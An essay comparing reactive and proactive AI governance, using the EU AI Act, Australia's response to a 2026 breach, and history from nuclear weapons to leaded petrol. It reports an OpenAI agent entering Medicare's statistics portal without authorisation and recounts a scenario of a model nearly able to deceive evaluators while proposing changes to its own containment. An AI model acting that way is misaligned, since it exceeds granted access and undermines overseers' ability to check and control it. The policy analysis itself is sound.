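# Reacting to AI risk or shaping it in advance, and whether influence over AI declines with time

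## What it means to react, to prepare and to have leverage

A government worried about advanced AI may want to know about the largest training runs, the long computations that turn data into a working AI model. It can require companies to report these runs now, before any such model has caused a serious accident, or it can wait for an accident and write the rule once investigators know what went wrong. Requiring reports now is a proactive strategy, which means acting on a forecast risk before harm, or clear evidence of it, has appeared. Waiting is a reactive strategy, which means responding after harm or clear evidence of it appears, by limiting the damage and learning from it. People who want AI to turn out well have argued for both. Much of their disagreement is about whether influence over AI shrinks as the systems grow more capable and as more money, habits and power come to depend on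 them.

The European Union chose to act early on training runs. Its AI Act uses training compute, the total calculation that goes into training a model, as a rough sign of danger. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, and may argue that its model is an exception that poses no such risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a run that size at tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies trained such models at the time. Lawmakers had to choose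 the threshold without an accident to learn from, and the Commission is now reviewing it.

Australia is an example of reacting, though more by circumstance than by choice. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help) was researching medical spending when it entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, without authorisation. OpenAI disclosed the breach in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026). The government ordered a review, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all its recommendations. The plan would make it compulsory to report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by AI systems, and would create a regulator that can impose penalties, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune,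 *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). A bill is due in 2027.

A country that plans to wait for evidence before acting needs some way of receiving it. In this case the reactive strategy appeared to go well, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records and the government drew a clear lesson from a small harm. But the government could react only because OpenAI told it about the breach, and both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that such disclosure was at their own discretion. OpenAI says it did not learn of the breach until August.

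### Between waiting and acting early

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted reactive and proactive approaches to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He summed up the reactive approach as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". The proactive approach, he wrote, takes foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to bear the moral and economic costs of prevention. Lawyers draw a similar distinction for everyday harms, between regulation in advance and lawsuits afterwards. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski for the view that regulation in advance lets a society decide collectively how AI systems are designed, and may prevent injuries that a court could only compensate.

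Most actual policy falls somewhere between these ends. A town that buys a fire engine is preparing to react, because it spends money before any fire but forbids nothing. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed similar preparations for the United States in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They wanted the government to interview staff at AI companies regularly, place inspectors inside the companies and run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also wanted written plans for particular emergencies, each with triggers fixed beforehand, and regular drills to test the plans. AI companies rehearse too, and Curi (2026) reported on their preparations for a worst case in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*.

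One item on the list from Wasil and colleagues is closer to the proactive end. They urged the government to make sure companies protect model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, before the models become dangerous. This early step is meant to preserve officials' ability to react later, since they may have few ways to respond once a thief has copied the weights.

A law can also fall in the middle of the range if it takes effect on a trigger. The EU's notification duty was enacted before any accident, but it does not apply to a developer whose models stay below the threshold. Where a policy should fall on the range depends partly on the harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends prompt containment for harms that happen often and spread fast, and monitoring with early adjustment for effects that build up slowly. Where the damage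 could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down.

That scheme assumes that governments can see what is going on, and many cannot yet. The World Internet Conference used public information up to the end of August 2026 to examine 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The other countries may learn little if they choose to wait and see.

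Acting early is risky because a forecast can be wrong, and a rule built on it can burden harmless work. Waiting has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But waiting also runs into the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, and hard to change once they are known. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments build the capacity to act early and on a large scale, and also make rules that respond quickly to changing conditions. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much effort to use now and how much to hold back. Deciding that requires a measure of what effort achieves at different times.

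### Leverage

Leverage is how much a given amount of effort, by a given actor at a given time, improves the expected outcome, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) uses a similar concept he calls influentialness, which is the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. He excludes investment because money saved today and spent in ten years does its good in ten years.

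Influence, in MacAskill's sense, depends on what a person could do, whether or not they do it, and on what they know. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the chance to shape the whole human future but no means of knowing it. This person lives at a pivotal moment but has almost no influence, because they cannot recognise the chance and so cannot make use of it.

A claim that leverage is rising or falling is incomplete unless it specifies whose leverage. MacAskill points out that even if the present offers extraordinary opportunities to safeguard the future, a farmer in the Central African Republic has no access to them. Governments also differ in their leverage. After the Medicare breach, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), recommended that Australia keep encouraging leading AI firms to do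 research and training there, to gain leverage with them. A state that hosts no major developers starts with less leverage than one that hosts several, and either state's leverage can change while the other's stays the same.

A claim about leverage must also specify what the leverage is over. Many writers care most about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. They usually associate it with superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Bostrom's early illustration was a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes preventing takeover from making the future better if no takeover happens in its note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously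 Higher-Leverage* (2026). The benefit of preventing takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by the value of the future that survives. The benefit of improving the future is the gain in value multiplied by the probability that there is no takeover.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% and that the future in that case is worth 50 on a scale of 100. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the expected value. Raising the future's worth by one point adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Someone who could do either equally easily therefore has more leverage over the quality of the future. If the chance of avoiding takeover were only 40%, raising the future's worth by one point would add just 0.4, and they would have more leverage over preventing takeover.

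Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world. Forethought compares three of them, in which AI systems can do all of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A programme that trains students for ten years could matter a great deal if the 2045 date is right, but very little if the 2027 date is. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy *if* a given timeline turns out to be true. This doesn't include how likely the timeline is, so someone choosing what to do also has to consider that.

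People who watch for the wrong event can also misjudge how long they have to act. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo draws attention to the point of no return, after which the people concerned can do little to change the outcome, even if the outcome comes later. A related term, lock-in, describes a state in which people can hardly change an arrangement any more. The arrangement need not be catastrophic, and could be a technical standard that everyone has built on or a government that nobody can remove.

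### More influence in total, less per person

Leverage can fall while the total influence of the people working on a problem rises. In another invented example, a group trying to prevent some kind of AI accident cuts the probability of the accident by a multiplier times the square root of the group's size. The square root represents diminishing returns, because the early recruits take the most useful jobs. The multiplier represents how good the available openings are.

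| People at work | Multiplier | Total cut in probability | Cut added by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 2 percentage points | 0.04 points |
| 100 | 0.4 | 4 percentage points | 0.02 points |
| 100 | 0.8 | 8 percentage points | 0.04 points |

When the group grows from 25 to 100, its total influence doubles and a newcomer's leverage halves. If better opportunities then double the multiplier, for example because a new law gives inspectors access to the companies, the newcomer's leverage returns to its original level and the group does four times as much good as at the start. The arithmetic follows a model by the economist Philip Trammell that MacAskill adopts. The model uses the amount of resources, the rate at which returns diminish and a multiplier for the opportunities of the time.

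MacAskill made the same distinction in an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He wrote that the twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but that a single person trying to improve the long-run future could have had more effect in the seventeenth, when a fifth as many people were alive.

So a fall in leverage is not always bad. If it comes from crowding, the world is safer than before, and the only loss is to people who could have done more by joining earlier. If the multiplier has dropped, the same people are achieving less, and recruiting more of them may not make up the loss. People who favor proactive strategies are worried about a falling multiplier.

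### What could push leverage down or up

The technology might become harder to control. In a scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote for government planners, a company's newest model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. It behaves helpfully, but the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. It also proposes improvements to its own containment, which the scientists do not always understand. An hour of testing that would have exposed a fault in an older model now yields an ambiguous result. The scenario is invented, and better testing methods could offset the problem, but it illustrates how the same effort can give less control over a newer model, even in a company that wants to be careful.

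Interests and dependence might instead become hard to change, a process called entrenchment. This can happen even with AI that is easy to control. In one future Kokotajlo describes, fairly weak systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development. The people who wanted restraint wish they had built a political movement while the opposition was smaller. The obstacle in this case is people with jobs and investments to protect, and technical research does little to persuade them.

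Decisions might also pass to AI systems. The World Internet Conference observes that AI is already moving from supplying information to supporting decisions and carrying out tasks. A campaigner can try to persuade a minister, and a court can question an official, but both lose some influence if the minister and the official routinely approve a system's recommendations because they lack the time or skill to check them. This could happen without any system being hostile or anyone profiting from it. The remedy would be to decide which choices must stay with people who have the time and skill to make them.

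Other forces increase leverage, and the most general is better knowledge. MacAskill thinks a well-educated European in 1600 would have done more good by passing money on to the present than by spending it directly on the long-run future, since such a person still believed that witches could summon storms. He also gives an example in which you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources correctly, for a gain of 1, and a later person has an 80% chance. Handing the resources over raises the expected gain from 0.6 to 0.8, so it would be worth giving up as much as 0.2 to do so. The calculation holds only if the later person still has a comparable choice to make, and a point of no return would remove that choice.

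Extra money or staff always adds to total influence, but as the table shows, it adds to leverage only when it supplies something that existing effort lacked. A safety researcher who gains access to powerful computers gets more done in a day, but adding a hundredth researcher to a crowded problem may not increase how much each one gets done. Forethought expects that more time before the decisive period would let people found organisations and train newcomers. It might also let them hire AI systems as researchers, which could absorb large sums far more easily than recruiting people could. In the same note, Forethought expects crowding to increase and access to the leading AI projects to shrink.

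Public will can also rise, sometimes suddenly. According to PM&C, warnings of incidents like the Medicare breach had come months before. But the government committed to compulsory reporting only after the breach, which the reviewers called a "galvanising opportunity". An official who argued for such reporting in May 2026 probably had much less leverage than one who did so in October. The next incident may be more severe, or may come after businesses and public services have grown too dependent on the systems for a government to act on what it has learned.

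## How earlier technologies were controlled, early or late, 1939 to 1987

History can help answer whether influence over a technology shrinks with time. Influence over nuclear weapons fell within a few years of the first warnings. Influence over ozone-destroying chemicals was higher in 1987 than in 1982, and governments agreed to limits that the industry had resisted for a decade. Genetic engineering is an example of early caution, while the American drug law of 1962 was a reaction to a disaster.

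### Physicists and secrecy, 1939 to 1940

A few physicists were the first people who could have slowed the atomic bomb, and one of them, Leo Szilard, saw the problem years ahead. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worked since 1933 on the idea of a chain reaction, in which each atomic nucleus struck by a particle releases two more particles, which strike other nuclei in turn. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, describes a letter that Szilard sent in the mid-1930s to the head of physics at Oxford. He proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

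In December 1938 chemists in Germany split the uranium nucleus. A bomb was possible only if the splitting nucleus gave off enough neutrons to split others. Just two groups were testing this, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

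Szilard's friends sent Joliot's team in Paris a proposal on 31 March 1939. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to support the plan, but Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, feared losing credit and funding, and believed that a bomb was many years away. They had also seen signs that the Americans were already publishing, partly because of an error in a news release. On 22 April, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The news prompted physicists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments.

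By 1940 scientists had less left to protect than in 1939, but they could still keep some findings secret. That year the Columbia group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret at a senior colleague's request. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead and never obtained enough of it. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. France was collapsing, and many scientists who would have opposed censorship six months earlier now accepted it.

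Weart concludes that late secrecy may be far better than none. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a reason for doubt. Soviet physicists noticed that fewer American papers on fission were appearing, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder. The secrecy may therefore have alerted the Soviet Union, even if it slowed Germany.

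### The bomb and the treaties, 1944 to 1968

By 1944 control of the atomic bomb had passed to heads of government. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks before an arms race began. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), his main effect on Roosevelt was to make him think Bohr might be a security risk. In September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned officials that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

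Their most detailed plan for using it was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to write. It judged inspection alone inadequate and proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while nations kept their power stations and peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement broke down. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) conceded that the plan would probably speed up the loss of the American monopoly, but held that the monopoly "will inevitably disappear" in any case.

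President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a harsher version to the United Nations in June. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no veto to protect them. "To delay may be to die," he told the delegates, in the speech printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and left the surrender of American bombs to the end. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all bombs within three months and keep the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council, the plan could go no further, and it had failed by early 1947, according to the US government history published by OSTI.

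Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Any sequence of steps favoured one side, because only the United States had the weapon. Many officials in Washington also did not believe that their leverage was running out. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium it needed. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would last until 1956, but it ended with the Soviet test of August 1949.

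Stalin's decision to build the bomb may have ended the chance of international control well before the first Soviet test in 1949. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme. If he was right, the chance was lost four years before the test and ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and better diplomacy in 1946 would probably have changed little. It is harder to say whether an approach in 1944 would have made a difference, because historians have had much less access to the Soviet side than to the American one.

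When early control of a technology looks unlikely, the argument for it can become an argument for early force. Between 1945 and 1949, the belief that time was short led several American generals and commentators to favour attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. One listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing for this in a speech, because it would be too late once the Soviets had one.

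Some control came later. By 1964 Britain, France and China had joined the United States and the Soviet Union in testing bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let these five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while other members agreed to forgo them and admit inspectors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. One argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread. By then the chance of a world without nuclear weapons had gone, but leverage over how many countries had them had increased. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have the bomb.

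### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to the early 1980s

Biologists had an advantage that Szilard lacked, because nobody was at war and no government yet wanted what they were making. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to other DNA, making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* examines this case for its lessons about AI. Some researchers worried that bacteria carrying recombinant DNA might cause new diseases. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to halt certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most complied.

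About 150 people, mostly scientists but including 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, according to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025). They agreed on a scheme that matched laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it paid. NIH funding made the guidelines effective in universities but gave the agency little hold over private companies, though hardly any industry existed yet to resist.

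The public then demanded a say. On the day the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the work. A citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city passed rules stricter than the federal ones. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Strict early rules did not drive the work out of the city, though one city with two famous universities is thin evidence about regulation in general.

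The feared diseases did not appear. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of the 1970s, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. The precautions had slowed some researchers, but officials could withdraw them as they learned more, whereas an organism that had escaped and begun to spread might have been impossible to contain. That difference justified caution in 1975 even if the danger later turned out to be small.

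The Asilomar conference is hard to judge, because the record would look the same whether its rules prevented harm or the danger never existed. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* reports that people generally regarded the meeting and its guidelines as a success. An article in Issues in Science and Technology gives biologists less of the credit, describing their self-policing as a small part of a longer negotiation with local citizens and officials. A participant interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) remembered that most of the scientists were excited about doing the work, although worries about its dangers had prompted the meeting.

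Veterans of the conference returned to Asilomar 25 years later. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), they agreed that it had succeeded only because the organisers had limited discussion to safety. That excluded how people might deliberately use the technology. Around the time of the original conference, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, despite signing a treaty against such weapons in 1972. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can agree quickly on how to avoid accidents, but poor evidence that they can control how others use their discoveries.

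### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules.

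Americans acted on the forecast anyway, starting with aerosol sprays, where it was easiest. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax, a large consumer-goods company, gave up CFC sprays in 1975 and others followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and federal agencies phased out most of the rest. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, asked regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

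Leverage over CFCs then fell for several years. With the spray cans gone, the public lost interest. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss dropped from 16% in a report regulators used in 1980 to between 2% and 4% by 1983. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for further limits. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale. Other uses of CFCs grew enough to cancel out the cut from sprays. An observer in 1983 could reasonably have concluded that the early campaigners had overreacted.

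In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Researchers argued about whether CFCs were the cause, but the word "hole" alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline had not. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of worldwide limits. It had favoured delay in the late 1970s because global CFC production was not growing and it expected answers soon. Now production was rising again and the answers might take decades, so the company thought it prudent to limit emissions while research continued.

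Money also played a part. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the American spray-can bans had left factories with too much capacity, which kept CFC prices and profits low. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Buyers could afford the higher price, since the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but they would not switch unless governments restricted CFCs. Dialogue Earth notes that in 1980 DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute. An international limit would therefore create a market in which DuPont expected to do well, and would also bind its European competitors.

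Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They did so before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, so the treaty was partly proactive even though visible damage had prompted it. Stronger evidence arrived within months. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and an environmental lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that a late conversion was better than none (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The treaty has since halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

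Historians differ over who deserves credit for the Montreal Protocol. Diplomats spoke of a new era of statesmanship, while DuPont's executives insisted they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe consider the company's commercial interests essential, along with the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. Falkner (2005) likewise argues that accounts centred on governments leave out how companies and their technology shaped the rules. Accounts also differ on how far DuPont had changed its position. Smith (1998) describes it lobbying for deeper cuts between 1986 and 1988, while Maxwell and Briscoe report that it wanted a slower transition than regulators did and, until the evidence grew stronger, publicly denied that the science justified an immediate reduction.

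Early action made the later treaty easier to reach, and waiting did harm. The bans of the 1970s had reduced the profits that DuPont would otherwise have defended, and the controversy had started the search for substitutes. The pause in the early 1980s slowed that search and let more CFCs into the air, where they last for decades and no treaty could remove them. Scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close only around the 2060s. Governments could recover from some delay because the ozone layer repairs itself once the chlorine declines.

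### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

American drug regulation became stronger because of a disaster that happened mostly in other countries. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In late 1961 doctors linked it to severe malformations in newborns, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies, many of whom died.

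Few of the people harmed by thalidomide were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. She could refuse because of a 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people in 1937, which required companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. But her power was limited. A drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time, and the company had already given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials.

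Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over high prices, but his bill was making little progress. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and Congress passed a law in October. The publicity had given reformers more leverage, much as news of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal did in Australia in 2026. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. They also had to obtain consent from most patients in trials. The law left out Kefauver's measures on prices.

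The damage to the children and their families was permanent, but the harm to society was limited. No new injuries followed once pregnant women stopped taking the pills, other sedatives were available, and no country's economy depended on this one. Lawmakers could learn from the disaster and still have time to prevent the next. Even so, the United States escaped the worst of it because a law passed in reaction to an earlier disaster had already given Kelsey the power to refuse a drug before it was sold.

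The effect of the 1962 law on new medicines is still in dispute. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that it had sharply reduced their number without making them better. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law. The thalidomide disaster gave Kefauver enough support to pass the reform, but the requirement to prove that a drug was effective addressed a different problem, since thalidomide did help people sleep.

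### How far the comparisons reach AI

AI has something in common with each of these technologies, and differs from each in a way that affects leverage.

| Case | What AI shares with it | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Rival states fear falling behind, and the work needs scarce inputs | Private companies lead, and software is easier to copy than uranium is to enrich |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers raised the alarm before any disaster | The largest developers do not depend on public grants |
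| CFCs | A few companies dominate production, and the harm can cross borders | No ready substitute offers the same benefits |
| Medicines | Developers can test a product before release | Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded |

Writers on AI have paid most attention to the nuclear case. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Some proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced computer chips as a similar bottleneck. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the comparison goes far, partly because AI is already spread across the economy and inspectors may find it harder to verify what a country is doing. They add that more nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can strike back after any attack, and they see no similar limit to the advantage from AI. If they are right, rivals in AI may never reach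 the kind of stalemate that helped make the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

Four famous cases cannot show how often early action succeeds. People remember them because something dramatic happened or an alarm drew wide attention, and other cases would lead to a different conclusion. Companies sold leaded petrol, for example, for decades after doctors had warned that it was harmful. Cases in which regulators stifled a technology over a danger that never existed would be equally useful, but they are hard to find because nobody sees the lost benefits. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the years they studied amount to a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore put more weight on how people formed beliefs and made decisions than on who won.

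The chemicals that governments restricted in 1987 were the same ones that Molina and Rowland had warned about in 1974, so thirteen years of research and argument still applied to them. AI systems, by contrast, change so quickly that evidence about one generation may not hold for the next.

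## Irreversible choices and the Collingridge dilemma, 1974 to 1989

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of delaying a choice that cannot be undone. They considered an owner deciding whether to develop wild land. The owner can still build next year after leaving the land alone this year, but cannot get the wilderness back after building. The benefits of keeping the land wild are uncertain, and the owner will know more about them later.

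An invented example shows why this matters. In the first of two periods, a dam in a wild valley would earn 1 more than leaving the valley alone. In the second, the dam is equally likely to be worth 20 more than the wild valley or 16 less, an average gain of 2. Building now is worth 3 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages will build. Waiting lets the planner learn which value is correct before deciding. Half the time the planner then builds and gains 20, and otherwise leaves the valley alone and loses nothing, so waiting is worth 10 on average.

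Without the new information, waiting would be worth only 2. The other 8 is quasi-option value, a form of option value that the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The planner should build at once only if the dam would earn more than 8 in the first period. This result doesn't depend on the planner being risk-averse, since the calculation gives gains and losses the same weight.

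Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion from the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible costs

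The same reasoning can support early action. If a factory's waste could ruin a lake for good, it is safer to control the waste first, because people who later decide they don't value the lake can lift the controls. But precautions can be irreversible too. A town that builds a treatment plant can't get its money back if it later learns that the waste was harmless. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy, like the benefits at stake, may be impossible to recover, as when a company buys equipment that has only one use.

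So irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to act or wait. Decision-makers have to compare what each choice would make permanent and how likely they are to regret it. A rule that makes AI companies report large training runs is easy to repeal, but a ten-year ban on a line of medical research could lead to deaths that repealing the ban wouldn't undo.

The result also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed planners would learn about the consequences of development as time passed, whether or not they developed the land. If planners could learn only by building, a small trial might be better than either waiting or building the whole dam. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but can fail when people strongly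 prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

Much of what people know about a technology comes from using it, so waiting for information can mean letting the technology spread.

### Collingridge's remedy

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, who described it in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its effects, and by the time they know more, control "has become costly and slow".

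Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers often cite this dilemma without its remedy. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could still correct after their forecasts had failed, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the information problem. One of his measures was "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because dropping them would waste less money. He also asked how soon people would discover a mistake and how much worse off it would leave them.

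For example, a country can meet its expected electricity demand with a few huge power stations or many small ones. The huge stations may produce cheaper electricity if the forecast is right. But if demand turns out lower, a planner building small stations can stop early, while one building a huge station may be left with a half-built plant and years of debt. Collingridge was willing to give up some economies of scale for this freedom. According to Genus and Stirling, he looked for warning signs such as long construction times and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

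Collingridge also described how a forecast can help make itself true. Energy planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they build extra capacity. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the rising demand appears to prove the planners right. He called this the hedging circle. Competition can have a similar effect, because rival firms or countries put all their effort into improving one design and stop exploring others.

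Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted decisions to involve the people a technology affects, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how to give them influence against more powerful interests. He also advised against any decision that can't be taken in small steps, which is hard advice for a government to follow when its rivals are taking large ones.

### Lead in petrol, 1921 to 2021

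Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's own cases. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop "knock", which happens when petrol ignites too early in a powerful engine. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead prevented it. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes early warnings about the compound. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. Within two years of the start of industrial production, about a dozen workers who made the compound had died, and many others had become mentally ill.

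The government called a conference in May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. He was describing the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 people over seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next forty years the industry paid for all the research on the compound.

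The industry was therefore partly responsible for the information problem. In 1921 Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol, which also prevented knock, and had praised the mixture to his fellow engineers. By 1925, after the company had invested in lead, he and his boss were denying that any alternative existed.

By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained a lead additive. The additive's maker refused to let dealers wholesale it if they used alcohol in other fuels, until the company lost an antitrust case in 1940. Engineers then forgot about the alternatives to lead. When a researcher at MIT began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that others had already done so.

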